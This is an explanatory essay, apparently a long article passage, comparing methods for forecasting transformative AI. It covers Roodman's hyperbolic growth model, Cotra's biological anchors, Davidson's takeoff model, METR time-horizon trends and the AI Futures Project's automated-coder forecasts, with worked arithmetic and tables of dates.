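The first term is the hyperbolic growth from before, with s in place of a. The second allows for a steady loss, such as forgotten knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random shock at every instant, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Because growth depends on current output, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows later growth, and an early invention speeds it up. In one set of twenty simulated histories that all began in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE.

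Roodman hoped that the random term would make infinity possible without making it inevitable, but it made little difference. His best estimate of B is 0.55, and in simulations that start from the world product of 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047. He puts the chance that growth never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, a figure that mostly reflects the form of the equation.

The 95% range around 2047 is 16 years either way, from 2031 to 2063. It measures how precisely the data determine the median, on the assumption that the equation is right, so it leaves out the possibility that growth follows some other law. The other dates in Roodman's paper give a better idea of how far the year can move:

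| Data used | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BCE, mostly one figure per decade after 1950 (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2073 |
| World product since 1 million BCE, mostly one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| An older series by the economist Brad De Long, from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
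| World population alone, since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Roodman only "mildly" prefers the version that gives 2047. He starts in 10,000 BCE to avoid the period before language, and uses one figure per decade because booms and recessions in annual data could hide the long-run trend. Both choices are sensible, but the second alone makes the date 26 years earlier.

The version that ends in 2000 is more worrying. The same method applied to data up to that year predicts an explosion in 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moves the date sixteen years later, to 2047, so the predicted date has receded almost as fast as time has passed.

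### What Roodman thinks it means

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He thinks a model that produces an infinity has gone beyond the conditions in which it works, and that something it leaves out has become important. One omission is delay, because in the equation every innovation spreads across the world instantly, in infinitely small steps. In the example with four inputs, each step lasts a generation, and the third step brings output to 1,764, which is enormous but finite. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports the same result for a related growth model, which has a singularity when time is continuous but not when it advances in steps.

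He takes the projections as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could someday "spike or plunge". Johansen and Sornette (2001) had offered a similar reading in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They found a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, in population, economic and financial data, and took it to mean an abrupt change to a different pattern of growth. They thought the transition had begun because population growth had already peaked in 1970.

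To show what a plunge might look like, Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy. Sunlight slowly renews them, and production uses them up. At first the extra input helps, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years sooner than in the version without it. Then the growing economy consumes resources far faster than they recover, their stock collapses, and output falls to zero. Roodman chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation does not predict when a collapse would happen. It also assumes that people keep depleting resources at the same rate per unit of output, however scarce those resources become. But it shows that an equation can reproduce the acceleration of the past without predicting that output will rise forever.

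### Ancient guesses and recent growth

Nobody knows how much the world produced in 5000 BCE. The early population figures are educated guesses, and where Roodman had no direct estimate of income per person before 1500, he assumed it rose in step with population. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. To test the effect of large errors, he divided the earliest figures by about 2.7, with smaller corrections for later ones, which moved the explosion to 2050. Multiplying them instead moved it to 2043. The test is good evidence that the date would change little if ancient output was higher or lower than he thinks, but weaker evidence about errors that change the shape of the curve, since it moves all the old figures in the same direction.

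The modern data are much better, but they are a bigger problem for the 2047 date. The next table compares actual growth in Roodman's series with the rate his fitted equation, without the random term, gives for the start of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
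| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

In the equation, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. But between 1960 and 2019 the economy became almost nine times bigger, and its growth rate was lower at the end than at the start. For 2019, the equation gives a growth rate of about 7%, more than twice the actual rate. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) also finds that world growth has been approaching a constant rate. That would make growth roughly exponential, and exponential growth has no explosion date.

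Roodman acknowledges the slowdown but says earlier ones each ended in a burst of innovation. The 19th century also departed from the pattern, in the opposite direction. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. A departure of a few decades therefore need not be permanent. He adds that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth, because economists get steady growth only by assuming that something else in the model grows steadily.

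The reply shows that growth could accelerate again, but not that it will do so in time for 2047. A return to the curve looks less likely because the population growth rate also began falling in the late 1960s and has not recovered. Population growth supplied most of the growth in world product until about 1800, so a renewed acceleration would need a new main source.

### An equation without AI

Roodman's equation contains only the size of the economy, so its result does not depend on any data about computers or AI. He names AI as the most plausible channel for an economic explosion because of what he thinks machines may become able to do, and the fitted curve neither supports nor contradicts that view.

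Alexander offers a more specific mechanism. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers without anyone having to raise and educate more children, which would repair the loop that broke around 1960. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a follow-up from Open Philanthropy, where Roodman worked, examines this possibility using a finite threshold: AI that makes world product grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

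Roodman's curve passes through that range before it reaches infinity. From the solution above, the growth rate at any moment is

1 ÷ [B(t* − t)]

With B at 0.55 and t* at 2047, growth reaches 20% in about 2038 and 30% in about 2041. For AI to put the economy back on the curve, it would therefore have to be doing a large share of the world's research by the late 2030s. The growth curve can't be used to predict whether that will happen. Models that estimate the computation needed for human-level AI are attempts to predict this.

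People might or might not control an economy growing at 30% a year. The equation describes how much the world produces and has no term for who decides how that output is used.

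## Estimating when enough computing power will exist

Compute models extend trends in computing to estimate when AI could transform the world. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this, projects how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they could afford enough.

The system these models forecast is usually called "transformative AI". Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's. A compute model estimates the year in which somebody could afford to train such a system, but building and deploying it would take longer.

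### The calculation

Three trends determine how much a developer can do:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The last factor accounts for better methods. If a new algorithm achieves the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples, even if the developer has bought no new chips.

Because all three trends multiply from year to year, it is easiest to count in powers of ten:

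years needed = log₁₀(threshold ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

Suppose the largest training run in 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the threshold is 10³⁵, an illustrative figure because nobody knows the real one. The gap is a factor of 200 million, or 8.3 powers of ten. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it gains about 1.2 powers of ten annually and closes the gap in about 7 years, in 2032. If it grows 3-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 17 years, until the early 2040s.

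| Threshold (operations) | Years at 2.5× growth | Years at 3× | Years at 12× | Years at 15× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 13.3 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 10³⁵ | 20.9 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 10⁴¹ | 35.9 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 12.2 |

An error in the threshold shifts the date less when computation grows faster. A tenfold error moves the date by two and a half years if computation grows 2.5-fold a year, but by only eleven months if it grows 12-fold a year.

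### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known compute model is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She announced it in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Although she warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well" and asked readers not to spread the key graphs on social media, the model became the standard reference.

Nobody has trained a transformative AI system, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training one would take. Biological processes have already produced human intelligence, and her six "anchors" are different ways of measuring those processes.

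| Anchor | What training would have to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on lessons that last seconds | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with lessons that last hours | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with lessons that can last years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
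| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low, according to a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends.

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) come to 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³, so by this measure human-level AI required only about ten times as much computation. Cotra's central estimate for the anchor was about 10²⁸, ten thousand times the brain's total, to allow for machines being worse at learning than children.

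The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, then ask how much experience it would need:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

When a program is learning to predict the next word of a text, each prediction can be checked immediately, but when it is learning to run a company, it may take months to see whether a decision was good. Cotra's short lessons lasted from one second to a thousand, typically about 32 seconds. Nine-hour lessons would require a thousand times as much computing power.

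For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the combined rate of computation in all nervous systems. Nematode worms are so numerous that she could ignore every other animal. The result was about 10⁴¹ operations. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* discusses this figure, reviews the criticisms and gives an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics. (Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the figure at 10⁴⁵.) The central estimates therefore run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹.

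To project how much computing power would be available, Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a billion dollars bought 10²⁶. She assumed that the number of operations per dollar would double every two and a half years, and expected better algorithms to add roughly 30% a year. She also expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly at first, then more slowly once a single run cost tens of billions of dollars, in the 2040s or 2050s.

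For each future year, she calculated the chance that the affordable amount of computing power would exceed each anchor's requirement, then took the weighted average. This average was about 8% by 2030 and 17% by 2036, and reached 50% shortly after 2050.

### Why Cotra moved to 2040

In 2022 Cotra published a revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Its timelines are her overall judgements, which in 2020 had been close to the model's output.

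| Chance of transformative AI | Her date in 2020 | Her date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

The most important reason was that she changed the event she was forecasting. In 2020 she had in mind a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could do most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it could quickly produce the more general one. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to get from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do science, and the first kind of AI makes them ten times faster, they would need only one year.

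This easier target also lowered Cotra's estimate of the computation required. She had given weight to long lessons because she thought a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. An AI programmer might not need that ability, since programming offers plenty of examples and quick feedback. So she gave more weight to short lessons, and added the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough.

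She also corrected her 2020 figure for operations per dollar, which was almost ten times too low. At the rate of hardware improvement she assumed, prices would take about eight years to fall that much. Her confidence in the whole approach also rose slightly because deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled.

Cotra's new dates gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers found it strange that the probability rose by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only one. Cotra replied that this shape makes sense during a spending boom. While budgets are growing fast, each year brings a large increase in computation and a good chance of crossing the threshold, but the boom can't last forever without transformative AI to pay for it. One reader agreed that growth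 would slow at some point, but answered that her numbers made sense only if she was quite sure it would slow right around 2040. Allowing for doubt about the timing would give a smoother curve.

Cotra suspected she was changing her mind too slowly to avoid looking foolish about her previous forecasts. But she also pointed out that most of her friends believed in short timelines and rarely challenged her with arguments for longer ones.

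### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's report, AI has no effect on its own development until the threshold year. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, thought this unrealistic and in 2023 published a model in which AI speeds up AI research.

His threshold is the effective compute needed to train AI that could do every task in the economy, which he put at 10³⁶ operations. In his central estimate, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% takes 100 times as much effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another 10,000-fold increase. He estimated this gap by combining seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

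The loop described in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) has two parts. Investors see impressive demonstrations and put more money into AI, which pays for bigger training runs. Davidson represents this as a moment of "wakeup", after which investment grows faster. Meanwhile, AI takes over part of chip and algorithm design. Both parts raise effective compute, so the next systems can do a larger share of tasks, including research tasks, and the loop repeats.

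The model's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), in which the blogger John Crox reran the model with newer data. Alexander's retrospective gives 2043. Going from 20% to 100% automation takes about three and a half years. Without the loop, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years at the model's starting growth rate of 2.5 times a year.

Progress is even faster after full automation. In Crox's version, effective compute grows more in the two years around full automation than in the previous decade, and superintelligence arrives one or two years after AGI. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey thought such a quick transition unlikely, and Davidson's loop leaves out factors that could slow it down.

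The most serious of these may be the supply of chips for experiments. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project and people concentrate on the rest, the work might go twice as fast, but only if the experiments don't have to wait for computers. One critic of Cotra's 2022 revision noted that two of the benchmark results that had impressed her came from fairly simple methods run on enormous amounts of computation. Replacing the researchers with machines would not have made those computers faster. Davidson considers it a significant weakness that the companies in his model don't base their investments on what would be profitable.

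### What the trends turned out to be

Alexander and Crox both compared the old assumptions with later measurements, most of them Epoch AI's.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× (Cotra) | 1.35–1.6× |
| Money spent on the largest training runs | Close to the measured rate, according to Alexander | About 2.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× (Cotra) | About 3× |
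| Effective compute | 2.5× (Davidson, according to Crox) or 3.6× (both, according to Alexander) | 10.7–12× |

Sarma and colleagues estimate that training computation alone, not counting better algorithms, has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the old assumption may be a mistake, since he gives the same number for the measured growth in computation without algorithms. Crox describes the measured rate as five times faster than the assumed one, which is roughly the ratio of the yearly growth factors, 12 and 2.5. But the date depends on how many powers of ten are added per year, and on that basis the measured rate is 2.7 times faster.

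The biggest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the input Cotra said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The last model needed 1/44 as much computation as the first to reach the same accuracy, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because the image-recognition researchers could work directly on a clear, narrow test, which nobody can do for transformative AI.

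Cotra's adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes later research which found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made most of the gains on the easy task of recognising images as well as a 2012 model, while many more gains remained at the frontier. Even without the adjustment, Cotra's estimate would have been far below the measured rate.

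By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because she entered single values for the price of computation and for algorithmic progress instead of ranges. This helps explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Crox changed two inputs in Davidson's model:

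| Version | Full automation possible |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12 times a year | Late 2034 |
| Threshold of about 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The growth rate is measured, but the new threshold is closer to a guess. Crox judged that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Such systems took roughly 10²⁷ effective operations to train, and Davidson's gap from 2.5% to 100% is a bit more than five powers of ten, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10³² effective operations. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He also assumes that the share of research tasks AI can do approximates its share of all tasks in the economy, though much of the economy involves physical work.

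His scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. By October 2026 no AI system could do every job, so the earliest scenario will be wrong unless one can by the end of the year.

Training computation can't keep growing at its measured pace indefinitely. Large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. Crox estimates that the recent pace can continue until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its training data centres and about as much again to serve customers. He doubts that investors would pay for this unless AGI looked very close.

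If effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, it reaches the illustrative threshold of 10³⁵ in late 2032. If spending stops growing in 2030 but chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, the date moves only to 2034. If algorithmic progress also slows to the 1.3-fold a year that Cotra assumed, the date moves to 2041. A forecaster can therefore accept every recent measurement and still get a date in the early 2040s by expecting both spending growth and algorithmic progress to weaken after 2030.

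Cotra no longer holds to 2040 and has since indicated a median of 2031 or 2032, although for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. Some people still defend a date near 2050 for transformative AI, arguing that the world economy growing by 20–30% a year is a far more extreme outcome than AI that can do office work. That is a fair point, so the recent speed of AI progress has not refuted the date she gave in 2020. But it also makes 2050 a poor estimate of when AI might become dangerous, since a system could be dangerous without affecting growth.

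### Whether brains are a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for decades, rejected the method. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that how much computation a brain uses is no basis for estimating how much a computer needs. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) paraphrases him as saying that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

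In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that cheap hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s. It is hard to say whether he was right, because estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10¹² operations per second to more than 10¹⁸. That range alone shifts the projected date by fifteen years if effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and by between five and six years if it grows by a factor of 12.

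The anchor also led Cotra to the odd conclusion that a gain in efficiency was a reason for later dates. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs, so a finding that networks should get more data raises her estimate of the computation required. Several readers objected, and they seem to have been right, since developers could have gone on using the old method. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* added that a brain can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or working twice as fast, while a computer can simply be given more data. An artificial network much smaller than a brain might therefore reach human level.

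Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) answers that most of the critique concerns assumptions Cotra's report does not make, such as that developers would copy the brain or rerun evolution. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics have pointed out, but thinks the anchors can still set limits. He argues that because evolution produced human intelligence, anyone with as much computation as evolution used has a good chance of producing it too, however crude the method. On this reading, a date from the evolution anchor is a rough latest date, and 2050 is not a best guess.

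This is the strongest use of the anchors, though the limit it sets is loose. If nervous systems were only part of what evolution needed, and a developer would also have to simulate the environment, the true figure could be much higher than 10⁴¹.

The anchors may also have mattered less than either side thought. According to Alexander, removing all of them except the one that assumes a brain-sized network with lessons lasting hours to days barely changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. He isn't sure whether this was good design or luck.

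Other forecasters use thresholds that aren't based on biology. In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI built a model on the assumption that a system can do the work of writing a scientific paper if it can reproduce one so well that its version is almost indistinguishable from the original. They used measured relationships between computation and prediction error to estimate when training runs would be large enough for this. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033, although most of them expected slower progress than it showed. AI Futures bases its threshold for an AI programmer on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026).

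### Whether computation is what's missing

All of these models treat computation as the thing AI lacks. But in 1900 no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane, and by 1920 it was easy to buy one because people had worked out how to build them. Yudkowsky expected that people would similarly find a new approach to AI that made the old calculations irrelevant, probably before 2050, given how many were looking. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that today's language models lack a model of the world and an ability to plan, and that adding computation won't supply either.

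A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* replied that Cotra's framework doesn't assume computation is the bottleneck. Someone who believes the bottleneck is data can set the computation requirement very high and let it fall as fast as they expect data collection to improve. Cotra also gave about a 20% chance that the methods of 2020 would fail to produce transformative AI at any affordable scale.

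With this reply, the framework survives but loses much of its appeal, which is that prices and operations can be measured. If a forecaster enters a personal guess about data or ideas, the resulting date reflects that guess. One forecaster who replaced Cotra's inputs with his own got a median of about 2030. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that the model's complicated structure hid how much depended on one or two assumptions. He mainly meant the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and only briefly mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms.

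So far the record favours Cotra on the main question. From 2020 to 2026 AI improved mostly as developers used more computation and used it more efficiently, and Alexander sees no change of method large enough to break the trend. The closest is that, since 2024, developers have let models compute for longer before they answer. Progress could still stall on some ability that computation doesn't supply, and a forecast based on computing power would not predict it.

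The models also leave out government action. Cotra said she had not tried to include outside events that might halt AI research, much as the AI Impacts survey told respondents to assume undisrupted science. One reader of her 2022 revision thought this could turn out to be the largest omission. Advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars each and are hard to hide, so a government that wanted to slow AI could start with them. The reader pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that left it out would look bad in hindsight.

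## Projecting the length of tasks AI can complete

Some forecasts start from what AI systems can already do, rather than from a guess about how much compute will be enough. METR measures how long a software task can be before the best systems usually fail at it, and forecasters extend the trend until AI can handle projects that would take a person months or years. Most dates derived this way fall between 2027 and the early 2030s. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and has since moved its dates later and then earlier again.

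### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, expressed as the time those tasks take a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

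METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR times most tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

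An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the chance is 50%, whatever b is. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a system would succeed at 89% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

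The same system would have an 80% horizon of only half an hour, so the choice of success rate matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, when the best 50% horizons were already several hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

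A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Recent values and the limit of the test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the seven-month trend had continued from o3's release in April 2025, the best horizon in February 2026 would have been about five hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is about 12 hours.

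METR has changed its tasks, which complicates comparisons between its older and newer estimates. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 although the model was the same. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, which shows how wide those intervals are. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that had inflated some recent values.

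In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, including long ones the system often fails. When a system passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond its data. Forecasters can still project the trend from earlier models, but it has become hard to check against the strongest ones.

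### From a trend to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the projection is simple:

years to go = doubling time in years × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

If the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would require a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. That would take about 30 months, until mid-2028, if the horizon doubled every four months, and 52 months, until mid-2030, if it doubled every seven. For the horizon to reach 2,000 hours in early 2045, the doubling time would have to average about 31 months, several times longer than any METR has measured over a long period.

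| Target | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 12-month doubling | 31-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2045 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 | 2053 |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in either length change the date only slightly. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were actually six hours, every date would be one doubling time later. Making the target ten times longer adds thirteen months at the fastest rate in the table. A longer target alone can't move the date to the mid-2040s, because a horizon that doubles every seven months would exceed 30 million working years by early 2045.

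Critics have mostly questioned what the horizon means rather than the arithmetic. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to measuring difficulty by human time. His objection has some force, since a job can take a person all day because it is tedious or because it requires a new idea. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about twenty times longer on a class of programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies.

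METR itself makes similar points. The people it times are closer to new hires than to employees who know a project well, so its figures probably overstate how long an experienced employee would need. Most jobs are also messier than the tests. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

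How much this delays the date depends on whether AI is improving as fast outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from less robust data. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of the software horizon but doubles just as often, AI reaches any given length 6.6 doublings later than in software. That is a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and almost four years if it doubles every seven. The delay would be much longer if progress on messy work were slower, or if a year-long horizon on tidy tasks never led to AI being able to do a year of real work.

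Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the trend was of little use for predicting AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend still seems to be of little use for predicting AGI, but horizons have since grown faster than doubling every seven months, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts.

### The AI Futures model

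To turn AI progress into a date for superintelligence, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project simulate what happens when AI takes over the work of improving AI. Their main milestones are:

- An **automated coder** (AC) is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI.
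- A **top-expert-dominating AI** (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence comes after these milestones. *AI 2027* used a slightly more demanding first milestone, the superhuman coder, which also had to be faster than the best human coder and cheap enough to run in many copies.

The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates more and more coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. But experiments also need computing power, and somebody has to choose which ones to run. In the second stage, AI automates that choice, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Someone with good taste makes more progress with the same number of chips. In the third stage, AI does nearly all the research, and each improvement in algorithms makes the next generation of AI researchers better. Davidson's compute model has a similar loop, but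 this model concentrates on AI research instead of the whole economy.

The first version of the AI Futures Project's model, from December 2025, used METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. By August 2026 the project had decided that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, and also uses time horizons and company revenue.

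An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated in August that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The ratio is 19, or 4.2 doublings, so the automated coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

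| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | Late 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The two alternative values for current uplift are based on a METR study and a survey of Anthropic's staff. The study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In the April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 4 times as fast, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a compromise between these sources. Switching from one alternative value to the other moves the forecast date by two and a half years.

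### Measured and judged inputs

Much of the model has data behind it, but the inputs that determine when each milestone arrives are often judgements.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth in computation and research staff | Past trends, with a judgement about how they will slow |
| Present time horizon and its doubling time | METR's measurements, up to about 16 hours |
| Present coding uplift and its growth | Staff surveys, an experiment and private estimates, weighed by judgement |
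| AI company revenue | Company figures, with a judgement that growth will slow |
| The horizon, uplift or revenue of an automated coder | Judgement |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Mostly judgement, adjusted after one evaluation |
| How much weight each method gets | Judgement |

Eli Lifland's estimate of how quickly research taste improves rose in August from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, after he saw results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests AI on research tasks. Brendan Halstead's estimate was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's was 3, though all three work on the same model and had access to the same results.

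Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but it would be stronger evidence if separate teams had arrived at the same date. The same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, already had a date in mind, and admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards it.

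### Arguments about the shape of the curve

The technical dispute that most affects the date is whether the horizon's doubling time stays constant or shrinks. The argument for shrinking is that each doubling in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, while going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may take a real advance.

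Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to at most

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon reaches infinity in mid-2029, in the same way as output in Roodman's growth model. If each doubling is only 5% faster, infinity comes after 80 months, in late 2032. Yet the two curves reach 2,000 hours within four months of each other, around the turn of 2028. A forecaster who thinks an automated coder needs a one-year horizon can almost ignore the choice between 5% and 10%, but it matters a lot to one who thinks it needs a horizon of centuries.

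METR's evidence favours a constant doubling time, because an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But this fit can't show what will happen once AI does much of the research, since almost none of the data come from such a period.

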